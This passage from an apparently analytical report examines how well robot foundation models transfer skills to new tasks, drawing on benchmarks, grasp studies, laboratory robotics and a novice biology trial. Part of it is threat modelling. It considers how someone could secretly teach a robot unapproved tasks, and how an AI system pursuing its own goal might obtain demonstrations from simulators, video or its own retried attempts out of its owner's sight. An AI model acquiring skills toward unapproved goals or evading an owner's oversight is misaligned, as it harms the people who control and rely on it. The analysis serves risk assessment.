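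The engineers also put two recordings into the memory together, one of somebody unzipping a pencil pouch and one of somebody taking money out of it. The robot did the first job and then the second, with movements in between that neither recording contained. A person could build a longer job this way from a small library of clips, and the clips would be the same whether or not the money belonged to the robot's owner. The weights don't change, so an owner who compared the network before and after would find no difference.

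### What ten training steps change

The ten steps of training changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this to suggest that the training slightly rearranges knowledge the network already has and doesn't build anything new. If so, the robot could nearly do these tasks before the training, and a list of the jobs its owner had trained it for would badly understate what it can do.

The 0.15% is weak evidence for that conclusion. Ten small training steps can't change the weights much, so the figure might be just as low if the network had learned nothing. A small change in the weights can also produce a large change in behaviour.

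The small number of steps is stronger evidence, since a network with no relevant experience would presumably make almost no progress in ten. The result with one demonstration in memory is stronger still, because the weights don't change. The existing network can therefore already produce whatever the robot does in that case, given the right few seconds of input.

These results don't show what kind of knowledge the network already had. It may have a general grasp of how objects behave, or its training data may have contained many jars and zips. Generalist states that it did not engineer the ten tasks into the data beforehand, but they could still have been there. Skild AI, a competitor, objects in *Introducing S1* that rival work on learning from demonstrations, including GEN-1.5, largely covers tasks that are short or already present in training. Skild AI has an obvious interest in saying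 so, but Generalist's recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, among other places, and jars are common in homes.

A test with a dustpan is better evidence of a general ability. The company trained GEN-1.5 on five minutes of recordings in which people used a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then offered the robot other tools. The robot used a banana as a brush, but when given a dustpan, it lifted the block with the pan and tipped it into the bowl without verbal instruction. The goal stayed the same while the tool and the movements changed, the opposite of π0.7's reversed tasks.

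To check whether the robot had seen this before, Generalist searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar. The search compared words, so it could have missed a similar movement described differently, such as someone lifting a fried egg with a spatula. Generalist shows the robot improvising with the dustpan in a few example runs but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the robot can do this.

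In another example, a sheet of paper covered the bowl. The network had received a single gradient step of training, on recordings with no paper in them. The robot took the paper off, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back. This is helpful in a kitchen, but people also use covers to keep things out. Generalist had already conceded when it announced GEN-1 that improvisation can be a liability, because doing a physical job well includes knowing what not to do. With GEN-1.5, it found that the robot improvises more when trained for fewer steps, so the quickest training also holds the robot least closely to what it was shown. This is presumably because the network stays closer to its broad early training.

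### Fifty tasks and five demonstrations: GR00T 2

Nvidia, the chip-maker, presented its own model, GR00T 2, at a robotics conference in Texas in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the training data include 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that people wore while they worked. Handheld grippers supplied another 10,184 hours and remotely controlled robots supplied 23,500, so the head-camera video makes up about 92% of the total.

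GR00T 2 is a *world-action model*. It predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements that would produce what the video shows, whereas a VLA predicts only the movements. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* claims that VLAs are good at identifying objects and following instructions but struggle with movements they haven't seen. A network that can predict video has already learned something about how a towel folds or where a dropped object lands, and Nvidia argues that it doesn't have to learn such things from scratch when it is trained on a particular task.

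The company tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. With no demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. Infobae reports that the five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data and the extra training took about half an hour on a single gaming graphics card.

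The 95% is less impressive than it looks because Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the robot had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, as Infobae notes, citing TechRepublic. This selection nearly guaranteed a high average after five demonstrations. It probably raised the other two figures as well, since a task that a robot learns quickly is likely to be one it could already partly do.

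The results are still informative about tasks of that sort. The first demonstration added 31 points and the next four together added 24, so more than half of the gain came from a single demonstration. But someone with a hostile plan would choose the tasks the plan required, and some of those might never have passed Nvidia's 80% test.

Tasks that depend on touch are one likely group. GR00T 2 does not yet process direct touch data, and it sometimes overlooks small faults that a mechanic notices by feel, such as a screw that has gone only halfway in. Much of the somatic tacit knowledge in skilled work probably depends on touch, and more video would supply little of it.

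For long jobs, Nvidia added a language model that divides the work into steps, tracks progress and selects the next one. A human coach did this for π0.7. A Russian news report, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), gives results for three toys that the robots assembled from scattered parts. With the language model, they completed 97 or 98 of every 100, and without it between 71 and 84. So a person need not supply the order of the steps, though in a rubbish-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

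### Ten-minute jobs from one video: S1

Skild AI's S1, announced in August 2026, also works from one demonstration, but on much longer tasks. This ability was expected because S1 was trained for it. In training, the only description of each task was a demonstration, which could come from a different scene or a different body, and the network had to produce the matching movements for its own robot.

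The company reports four jobs that were not in the training data: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. Some last up to ten minutes. In the plant trial, the team had one video of a person potting the plant within six minutes of starting to record, and the robot began work five minutes later.

Skild AI compared this method with ordinary verbal instructions, using two networks with the same training data and nearly the same design. On familiar tasks, the robot did only moderately better with a video than with words. On unseen tasks, after 100,000 hours of training data, it succeeded 66% of the time with a video and 9% with words. These rates are averages over single steps, and a person corrected each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. A robot on its own would finish a whole job much less often.

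The company also made the comparison needed for the savings formula. It trained the network that takes verbal instructions on more and more remote-controlled demonstrations of the unseen tasks until it matched S1's 66%. That network needed roughly 380 demonstrations, while S1 needed one video, a saving of 99.7%. Both networks had the same earlier experience, so the saving comes from the way S1 learned to use a demonstration. Longer practice still produced the better robot, with the other network reaching 86% after 2,000 demonstrations.

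S1 can also depart from its video. When the video showed a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, it used the cup. Moving the objects or swapping them for similar ones did not significantly lower its success unless the new layout meant switching half the actions to the other arm. This fits the identical-elements prediction from the first section that a change of motion lowers success more than a change of object. A second video filmed with the new layout would presumably restore much of the lost success.

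### Goals that nobody demonstrates

Requiring a demonstration does little to stop a person who has an unapproved goal and access to the robot, because that person can give the demonstration, perhaps with harmless stand-ins for the real objects. They don't need to know anything about robotics, but they do need to be able to do the job themselves or have a suitable recording of someone doing it.

A recorded demonstration can also pass on to a robot some of what a skilled person knows but can't put into words. Generalist points out that showing someone how to seat two Lego bricks is far easier than explaining it. But the recording captures only what the sensors pick up, and a video doesn't record how hard the person pressed.

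The way a model is released also affects whether its developer can see what users teach it. Generalist offered GEN-1 to selected partners when it announced the model, and a company that restricts access this way could in principle watch what its customers teach. Nvidia has said it will publish the weights of GR00T 2 in December 2026. Anyone with a suitable robot and a gaming computer could then train the model on a new task in private.

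An AI system pursuing a goal of its own would have to find or make a demonstration, because nobody will demonstrate the task for it. It could get one from a simulator. Generalist put recordings from a simulator into GEN-1.5's memory, and the real robot then did some of the tasks, although its training had included no simulated data. The simulated run can come from a program that learned by trial and error inside the simulator, where mistakes break no real equipment. But something still has to solve the task there first, and the simulator has to be accurate enough for the solution to work outside it. These requirements are modest for a task with a block and a bowl, but would be hard to meet for a long process on equipment that nobody has modelled.

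Nvidia also generated synthetic recordings of robots performing actions that no operator had steered a robot through, and used them to train GR00T N1.5, an earlier model. The model succeeded in 38.3% of attempts across 12 such tasks, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor, so the method works to a degree.

Video of people is more promising, partly because there is so much of it. One way it can help is that large amounts of general footage make a robot somewhat better at everything. In Nvidia's tests on 72 tasks, success on a real robot rose from 50% with none of the human video to 70% with all of it, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. *InternW0* (2026) reports smaller gains for another robot model. When the developers added about 50 hours of human video to about 50 hours of robot data, success rose from 72.1% to 76.4% in tidy test scenes and from 13.7% to 22.0%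 in randomly altered ones. Some of that gain may come from having twice as much data.

Footage of the task can also replace the demonstration. GR00T 2 learned four laboratory procedures from video that people had recorded with cameras on their heads and wrists, and a two-handed robot had some success with all four without any remote-controlled practice at them. Nvidia found that human videos featuring unfamiliar objects raised N1.5's success with those objects from 15% to 55%. The laboratory videos showed the work from the worker's viewpoint, with the hands in view. An ordinary online clip, with its cuts and distant camera, would be less useful for training, but these results don't measure how much less.

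The robot's own first success could also serve as the demonstration. GEN-1.5 accepts recordings of earlier robot runs as demonstrations, and GR00T 2 completed four-fifths of its new tasks at least once with no demonstration. A system that could try a task repeatedly, recognise when it had succeeded and keep the recording might need no human demonstration. This is an inference from separate results on two models, and it holds only where the robot can fail and try again, which it could not do if the owner noticed the first spilled tin and stopped it.

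## Robots that fail when the scene changes: LIBERO-PRO and its successors

The π0.7, GEN-1.5 and S1 teams looked for new things their robots could do. Other researchers take a task that a robot already does almost perfectly, change something about the scene, and test whether the robot can still do it. Often it can't, and these failures are the strongest evidence from robotics that a skill can stay tied to the task in which a machine learned it.

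### A test that repeats the training

Most of this work uses LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and similar items. Researchers created it in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to another. VLA developers now routinely report a score on 40 of its tasks, in four groups that focus on layout, objects, goals and long tasks.

The usual test procedure provides little evidence about transfer. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A robot that had learned only 40 fixed routines could score close to 100%.

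In October 2025 Zhou and colleagues published LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of LIBERO. They changed the colour, texture and size of objects, moved objects to other places, reworded the instructions, and replaced backgrounds and lighting. In other tests they changed the task itself, for example by making a different object the target. They tested OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

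Models that had scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0%. This widely quoted drop comes mainly from moving the objects and changing the task. New colours, reworded instructions and new surroundings had smaller effects, which varied by model. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units, and it still succeeded on 38% of attempts in the goal task group after the objects were moved.

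### Whether the robots had memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized sequences of movements. Their main evidence comes from a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers put a tin of alphabet soup where the bottle usually stood, the robot took the soup. When they left the spot empty, the gripper closed on nothing, and when they moved the bottle a little, the arm still went to the old spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot fetched the dressing as usual. A model could also put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

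There is no correct response to "xxx", so a robot that carries on with its usual job may just be following a reasonable default. The moved bottle is better evidence, because the right response is obvious and requires only a slightly different reach.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed the models black images from every camera, and success dropped almost to zero. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the models replay a stored sequence of movements, because a robot doing that wouldn't need cameras. When the researchers blacked out only the camera that overlooks the scene and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. These networks seem to steer by sight, especially near the object, but to have learned to head for a location rather than for the object itself.

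Fei and colleagues also tested whether the models followed instructions. Without an instruction, a variant of OpenVLA did about as well on the object tasks as it did with one, and lost much of its success only on the long tasks. In a stricter test, they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to fetch the soup.

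The cause is probably the same one that kept π0.5 putting dirty plates in the bussing bin, which is that the pictures made the words unnecessary. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add that a recording contains many images, each with its own movement, but only one sentence. The data therefore vary much more in what the robot sees and does than in what people ask of it.

The two kinds of failure have different implications for transfer. An arm that fetches soup can probably grip a tin of tomato sauce too, so the problem for a person who wants the sauce is directing the arm to it. Better training could solve that without teaching the robot any new movement. The failure with moved objects is more fundamental, because the grasp itself works on only part of the table.

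### The disturbances that hurt most

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 tasks and seven kinds of disturbance. Fei and colleagues applied the disturbances one at a time to ten models, several of them variants of the same design. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) quotes later figures for π0.5, which was not among the ten. The middle column averages the scores Fei and colleagues give for each model.

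| What changed | Average of ten models, 2025 | π0.5, figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Position of the outside camera | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 30.5% | 76.6% |
| Image quality (blur, jitter) | 50.8% | 86.7% |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9% | 86.0% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 96.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 86.5% |
| Table and background textures | 67.5% | 95.2% |

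The two disturbances that reduce performance most, a different camera position and a different starting pose, don't change the task. A person who stepped to the left before picking up a bottle would hardly notice the difference. Of the four kinds of change described in the first section (goal, object, process and motion), these disturbances involve at most a small change of motion. That scheme evidently omits the viewpoint from which a robot learned, which matters to its performance. The fairly small loss from reworded instructions is not necessarily a strength, because a model that ignores its instructions would also lose little when they are reworded.

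The right-hand column shows why the 2025 averages no longer describe the better models. π0.5 lost about 12 points overall. It had trained on a wide range of robot data before LIBERO, but so had some of the ten models, so that breadth can't fully explain its smaller loss.

### Scores in 2026

Most models still fail under the harder alterations in LIBERO-PRO. Xu and colleagues report scores for moved objects and for changed targets in each of the four groups of tasks. OpenVLA and π0 score 0% on all of them. π0.5 averages 11%, almost entirely from moved objects, and never exceeds 1% when the instruction names a different target.

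Xu and colleagues raised the average to 27% by changing the order of training. They first train the action expert on pictures and movements without any words, then add the instructions. They argue that because the network can already move competently by that stage, it is less likely to learn to ignore language. On the layout tasks, it reached 62% on both alterations. The collapse to 0% is therefore out of date for the best methods, although an average of 27% still means that the robot fails nearly three times in four.

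*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 12 models in 270 simulated scenes with 50 attempts at each. Some scenes were new examples of the kinds of task and layout in LIBERO's training data. Others had kinds of object, layout, instruction or task that the data did not cover.

| | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
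| π0.5 | 64.1% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA, in second place | 47.2% | 14.8% | 33.6% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3% | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 32.9% | 7.2% | 22.3% |

SimpleVLA-RL's developers report 99.1% on the original LIBERO, but it scored 8.0% here, which is strong evidence that the original test rewards skills that don't transfer. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, because π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters and beat five models with 7 to 9 billion. Tasks that combined several steps in unfamiliar ways were the hardest. Nine of the 12 models never completed one, and π0.5 succeeded 22% of the time.

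Xiao and colleagues also applied several disturbances at once. π0.5 kept 43% of its normal performance when the arm started in a different pose and its movements included some random error. It kept 4.9% under eight simultaneous changes, including changes to the background, the camera image and the size of the target. The researchers chose these combinations because they greatly reduced the two strongest models' performance, so they are harsher than ordinary factory conditions. But a robot that left its usual workplace to carry out a plan elsewhere would probably meet several changes together.

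More training removed much of the weakness. The team took scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, set six aside, and fine-tuned π0.5 on the rest and on variations of them, using about 5,200 demonstrations in all. The model's score rose by 72.4 points on the six held-out scenes, which shared no task or layout with the training scenes. Six scenes is a small sample, and 5,200 demonstrations is far more than the single recordings that GEN-1.5 and S1 need. But training on some tasks improved performance on others, so the original failures were not due to a fixed limit of the network.

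### Familiar skills on the wrong objects

All of these results come from simulators, and some of the failures may be due to the graphics. Tsagkas and colleagues note that LIBERO's "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, which general knowledge would not help a network to recognise. They ran their own main experiment with a small real arm and ordinary objects.

The w²VLA researchers taught a robot two jobs at a time, with 16 demonstrations of each. In one pair, the first job was to pick up a carrot, turn it by 90 degrees and put it down. The second was to pick up a banana and set it down five centimetres further back. They then asked the robot to turn the banana or move the carrot back. It had practised both movements and handled both objects, so only the combination was new. They repeated this with three other pairs of jobs, such as poking a sponge and nudging a toy car, and compared w²VLA with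 π0.5 and a smaller model called OTTER.

| | Practised combinations | Swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

The scores for π0.5 and OTTER make the models look better than they were. An attempt earned one point for going to the right object, one for the right action and one for finishing the job. A robot that always chose the right object and then did the wrong thing would score 33.3%, and both models did roughly that. When told to turn the banana, they usually picked it up and set it down further back, which was the action they had practised with it. So they responded to the name of the object, unlike the models that fetched soup instead of tomato sauce, but usually not to the requested action.

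This result is striking for the theory of identical elements because transfer failed even though the old tasks contained every element of the new one. The movements were shared only in the researchers' description of the task. The two networks had apparently learned turning as part of handling carrots. Counting shared motor primitives could therefore overstate how much of a robot's skill will transfer.

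w²VLA learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded, which shows that they were not the obstacle. It receives the name of the object and the name of the skill separately. A pretrained network turns the object's name into a map of where the object is, and the rest of the model uses the skill's name to determine what to do there. In half of the training examples, the researchers also hide the detailed image so that the model can't infer the skill from the object's appearance. They tested removing this step on one pair of jobs, and the score for swapped combinations fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

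w²VLA also applied its skills to objects absent from the demonstrations, such as soft-drink cans and a lemon. It performed the requested action in every attempt and lost only 8.3 points overall. The failures came from shape, because a can calls for a different grip from an aubergine. But the design has a severe weakness of its own. On LIBERO-Plus, a new camera position cut its success from 88.6% to 9.8%, even though the researchers gave it the exact location of each object in the image.

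The experiment is small, with six attempts per combination, and its training was unusually narrow. π0.5 was fine-tuned for 40,000 steps on 32 demonstrations, which may have overwritten a more flexible skill it had before. Generalist's observation that GEN-1.5 improvises less the longer it trains on a task is consistent with this. If fine-tuning did overwrite that skill, an owner who trains a general robot on a few approved jobs may unintentionally make its skills harder to redirect. But the owner could not rely on this, because w²VLA's skills were easy to redirect even though it learned from equally narrow data.

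Xu and colleagues found a milder loss when they tested π0.5 on a real arm after 30 demonstrations per task. It put familiar objects on the requested plate or other container in 27 of 30 attempts. It succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts with unfamiliar objects, and in 16 of 40 when the containers and surroundings were new too. Their own model succeeded in 29 of 30, 17 of 20 and 28 of 40. They also tested two practised tasks in a row, putting things away in a box and then placing something on a plate. π0.5 could do both when a person gave the instructions one at a time, but when one prompt contained both, it tended to put everything in the box.

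### New meanings and new movements: DreamZero

So far the robots have mostly had to redirect or adapt movements they had practised. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Nvidia's claim that VLAs cope better with new meanings than with new movements. A VLA can carry a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned who she is from web data and how to carry things from robot data. It fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data contain no untying. It may learn what a shoelace is from captioned pictures, but they hardly show how to untie one.

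DreamZero, a model Nvidia published in February 2026, is built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Like the later GR00T 2, it predicts video as well as movements. The team trained it on about 500 hours of work by a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They then tested it on ten tasks absent from the recordings, including ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces, always in unfamiliar surroundings.

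DreamZero averaged 39.5% of the possible task progress. The best VLA with earlier robot training achieved 16.3%, and VLAs trained only on the same 500 hours stayed below 1%. DreamZero's scores varied widely between tasks, with 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% for shaking hands.

In a second test, on a one-armed robot, the researchers chose 20 tasks whose verbs never occur in the public DROID data. Each model made 40 attempts. DreamZero reached 49% task progress, against 33% for π0.5 and 31% for an earlier GR00T model. Ye and colleagues claim a more than twofold improvement over VLAs, which holds on the two-armed robot but not on this one. The published success rates correspond to nine complete successes in 40 attempts for DreamZero, three for π0.5 and five for GR00T.

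Even the VLAs' partial scores somewhat overstate their ability. According to Ye and colleagues, these models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which counted as some progress on many tasks. Models showed the same behavior in LIBERO, and here it appeared on real robots after thousands of hours of earlier training.

DreamZero's advantage supports the idea that a robot can gain knowledge of how things move from sources other than its own practice, but it doesn't show that the robot invents movements. The tasks weren't in the robot data, but the video generator had learned from a huge amount of web video, which presumably includes people ironing and tying their shoes. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong prediction in the video, which the arm then carried out accurately. It would probably do worst at tasks that people seldom film, and specialised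 hostile tasks are likely to be among them.

### Whether larger training sets change the picture

Defenders of the newest robots can argue that results from small models trained on one benchmark are weak evidence about GEN-1.5, whose predecessor already learned from more than half a million hours of human activity. This is partly right, because a network can rely on a bottle of salad dressing being in one fixed place only if its training data never shows bottles elsewhere, and data from thousands of kitchens does. The results for π0.5 fit this explanation, as it did better than older or narrower models on almost every simulated test described here. π0.7's results on unseen tasks fit it too.

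However, broader training did not remove these weaknesses. Even after broad early training, π0.5 scored at most 1% when a LIBERO-PRO instruction named a new target, and it still moved the banana when asked to turn it. Both failures followed fine-tuning on a narrow set of jobs, which is how a business would usually prepare a robot for work. DreamZero beat models trained on many more hours of robot data, so the amount of that data is not the only thing that matters. Memorisation is also harder to detect in a very large dataset, as the air fryer clips in π0.7's data showed.

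The memorisation explanation therefore seems right for many 2025 models, partly right for π0.5, and untested for the largest models, whose developers chose the test tasks themselves. Outside laboratories have tested π0.5 on real robot arms, but Tsagkas and colleagues and Xu and colleagues were each comparing it with their own model.

Repeating the swap test on the newest models would take only two objects, 32 demonstrations and a laboratory that isn't promoting its own model. If GR00T 2 or GEN-1.5 turned the banana as reliably as the carrot after the same narrow training, that would be good evidence that broad experience separates a skill from the object it was learned on. If it instead set the banana down further back, the half-million hours would have mattered less than the last 32 demonstrations. A companion test should use the models before any fine-tuning, on tasks that outsiders pick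 after training has ended, and should move the objects, the camera and the target one at a time. Outsiders can already do this for at least one video-predicting model, because Nvidia has released DreamZero's weights and code for running it on RoboArena, a public test on real robots. They can't search a company's private recordings for near copies of the tasks without the developer's cooperation.

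## Shared movements and complete plans: grasps, laboratory steps and a trial with novices

The robots that moved the banana when told to turn it had already practised every part of the new task. If better training let a robot apply any movement it has practised to any suitable object, approved work would prepare it for an unapproved goal to the extent that both use the same movements. Records of ordinary jobs give some idea of how much overlap to expect between very different kinds of physical work.

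### Housekeepers and machinists

Bullock, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Grasp Frequency and Usage in Daily Household and Machine Shop Tasks*, recorded two housekeepers and two machinists with head-mounted cameras during a normal working day. They went through 7.45 hours of video from each person and noted which grasps, or ways of holding something, the person used and for how long. One such grasp is closing the whole hand around a cylinder. Five grasps accounted for 80% of the housekeepers' time, and ten for 80% of the machinists'.

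*A preliminary investigation on the utility of temporal features of Force Myography*, a study of wearable sensors that detect grasping, picked seven of the most common grasps from these results. Together they made up more than half of all the grasps the four workers used. The study represented them with objects such as a drinking glass, a tennis ball and a pencil. Workers in these two trades therefore do much of their handwork with ordinary grips.

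The combined figure could still hide differences between the trades. *Quantification of finger grasps during activities of daily life* cites an earlier comparison of one housekeeper with one machinist, whose most common grasps differed. The mix of grasps also varies between household chores. In *Human grasping database for activities of daily living* (Saudabayev, 2018), precision grasps, which use the fingertips, made up about 55% of grasps in food preparation, while housekeeping and laundry relied more on whole-hand grips. Different kinds of work seem to use much the same small set of grasps in different proportions.

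However, a housekeeper who can make every grip a machinist uses still can't run a lathe. A list of grasps leaves out how hard to press, when to let go and what to watch for. This is another reason to doubt that counting shared motor primitives can predict transfer. If the primitives are as broad as grasps, almost any two jobs share most of them, even when skill in one helps little with the other.

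### Standard steps in a laboratory

Lists of laboratory steps already exist. sblabkribb's *Hardware Unit Operations*, last updated in August 2025, covers 45 operations for a *biofoundry*, a laboratory that engineers living cells with automated equipment. A single entry for liquid handling covers preparing, distributing, diluting and mixing liquids. Other entries cover heating, separation and measurement. Weighing has no entry of its own, although Dobado puts it near the top of a teaching list of basic operations in organic chemistry. The last entry, "Manual", covers preparing materials and anything else people still do by hand.

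Most of the entries describe what a machine does to a sample. For many of them, a robot working beside the machine would do nearly the same job, opening a container, loading it, pressing a button and taking it out again. The entries differ in what the container holds, which settings the machine needs and what should happen next. In *TARMAC*, Huang, Pipe and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint that existing descriptions of experiments list the steps of a procedure but not the robot actions that carry them out. They annotated recordings of work in a teaching laboratory and sorted the actions by purpose and physical demands. A robot can use these actions as primitives and combine them into longer routines.

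Governments restrict exports of some laboratory and factory equipment because it is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The skills for operating such equipment are dual-use as well. Moving liquids, mixing, weighing, heating and separating are categories broad enough to describe work in a school chemistry lesson, a vaccine plant or an illegal workshop. A robot that had mastered them all in approved work would probably need few entirely new movements for hostile work. But because the categories are so broad, a high count of shared steps would be weak evidence that the robot could finish the hostile job.

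### What laboratory robots can do

Current robots have not mastered all of these movements. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model for laboratory work, mostly in simulation. Their simulator builds procedures from reusable skills such as picking up, placing, pouring, stirring and pressing. Scripted robots carry out each procedure many times to produce training data. They completed even procedures of more than 20 steps in over 75% of runs, which implies a success rate of at least about 98.6% per step if the steps are equally hard and fail independently.

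The network trained on these recordings had to work from camera images and did much worse. The table compares it with eight other models on six simulated tasks, with 120 attempts at each. In the altered scenes, the researchers changed the position or appearance of objects, or the layout.

| Task | LabVLA, familiar scenes | LabVLA, altered scenes | Eight other models, familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
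| Pressing a button | 100% | 98.3% | 37.5–99.2% |
| Carrying a beaker | 85.8% | 85.8% | 20.8–90.0% |
| Putting a beaker on a heater | 83.3% | 87.5% | 0–99.2% |
| Opening a door | 65.0% | 65.8% | 0.8–65.0% |
| Picking up labware | 49.2% | 48.3% | 11.7–40.8% |
| Pouring a liquid | 43.3% | 34.2% | 0–45.0% |

LabVLA succeeded more often at carrying a beaker than at picking up labware, even though carrying includes a pick-up, so the success rate for picking things up evidently varies between tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how precise the contact has to be, and find that the number of steps matters less. Pouring is hardest because the tilt must be exact and the network gets no reading of the liquid's level. The network also had little chance to learn how liquids behave, because the training simulator represented liquid as a coloured shape and moved it to the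 other vessel when a pour succeeded.

The team also tried four tasks on a real arm, including pouring a liquid and operating a magnetic stirrer. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each and gave every model 50 attempts per condition.

| | Usual positions, clear bench | New positions, cluttered bench |
|---|---|---|
| LabVLA | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DreamZero | 87.0% | 75.5% |
| π0.5 | 85.0% | 71.5% |

DreamZero and π0.5 had learned mostly in homes and other everyday places, but they did about as well as the model that specialised in laboratories. So for short laboratory tasks, experience with ordinary chores, together with 50 demonstrations, seems nearly as useful as extensive simulated laboratory practice. This is better evidence of shared skill than a count of grasps, because it measures performance.

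Simulated practice did help X-VLA, a smaller model that had less to build on. After Ren and colleagues trained it on their laboratory recordings, its average over five of the simulated tasks rose from 49.3% to 64.3% in familiar scenes and from 43.7% to 63.0% in altered ones. Pouring in altered scenes improved from 25.0% to 65.0%, but picking up labware barely changed.

The real tasks had only three or four steps each. GR00T 2's laboratory procedures also suggest that household robots can move into laboratories. But Ren and colleagues place their own model, LabVLA, at the second of four levels, "Technician", which means following a fixed written procedure. LabVLA has not been shown to operate precision instruments in longer work, as a "Specialist" would, or to change the procedure in response to the results, as a "Scientist" would.

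### A trial with novices

People who have never worked in a laboratory already have every ordinary grip, so giving them laboratory work shows how much they still lack when the movements are not the problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people in Massachusetts, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in medical research.

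The trial tested whether language models help novices do dual-use laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no procedure and no training on the equipment. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a language model.

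The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. The table's rates for individual tasks are partly calculated from the differences and ratios reported for the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
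| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone, and four did so with a language model. Chance could easily produce that difference. The differences on the individual tasks are not statistically significant either, though the one for growing cells comes close. Because so few people completed the sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimate that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

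The trial was too small to settle this. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they observed, they had only a 73% chance of detecting even a threefold increase in the odds of completion. There are some signs that language models helped people make progress short of completion. More people in the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

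Language models helped novices far more clearly in tests on a computer than in the bench trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models as they answered biology questions and wrote code. It reports that those with access were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval it gives is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without a model and over 17% with one, a rise of roughly three and a half times. The contrast with the bench trial suggests that improvement on written questions is a poor guide to improvement at the bench.

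Hong and colleagues tested advice to people, so their results are not direct evidence about robots. A robot might fail at movements that novices found easy, or run a procedure without the slips a tired student would make. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is relevant here because more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with capable hands, proper equipment, written information and unlimited attempts. Most of them presumably lacked knowledge of the process and some practised technique.

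The completion rates also overstate how well the few who succeeded would do if they attempted the whole project alone. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous job, and the organisers had set up the laboratory, acquired the materials and simplified some of the tasks.

However, more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn the techniques from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to learn alone than experts think. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how something should look.

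### The chance of completing ten steps

The earlier calculation for five tasks new to π0.7 extends to plans of any length. If a plan has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing it is

P = pⁿ.

If a robot succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes all ten steps 2.8% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, so each step succeeds 91% of the time and all ten succeed 39% of the time.

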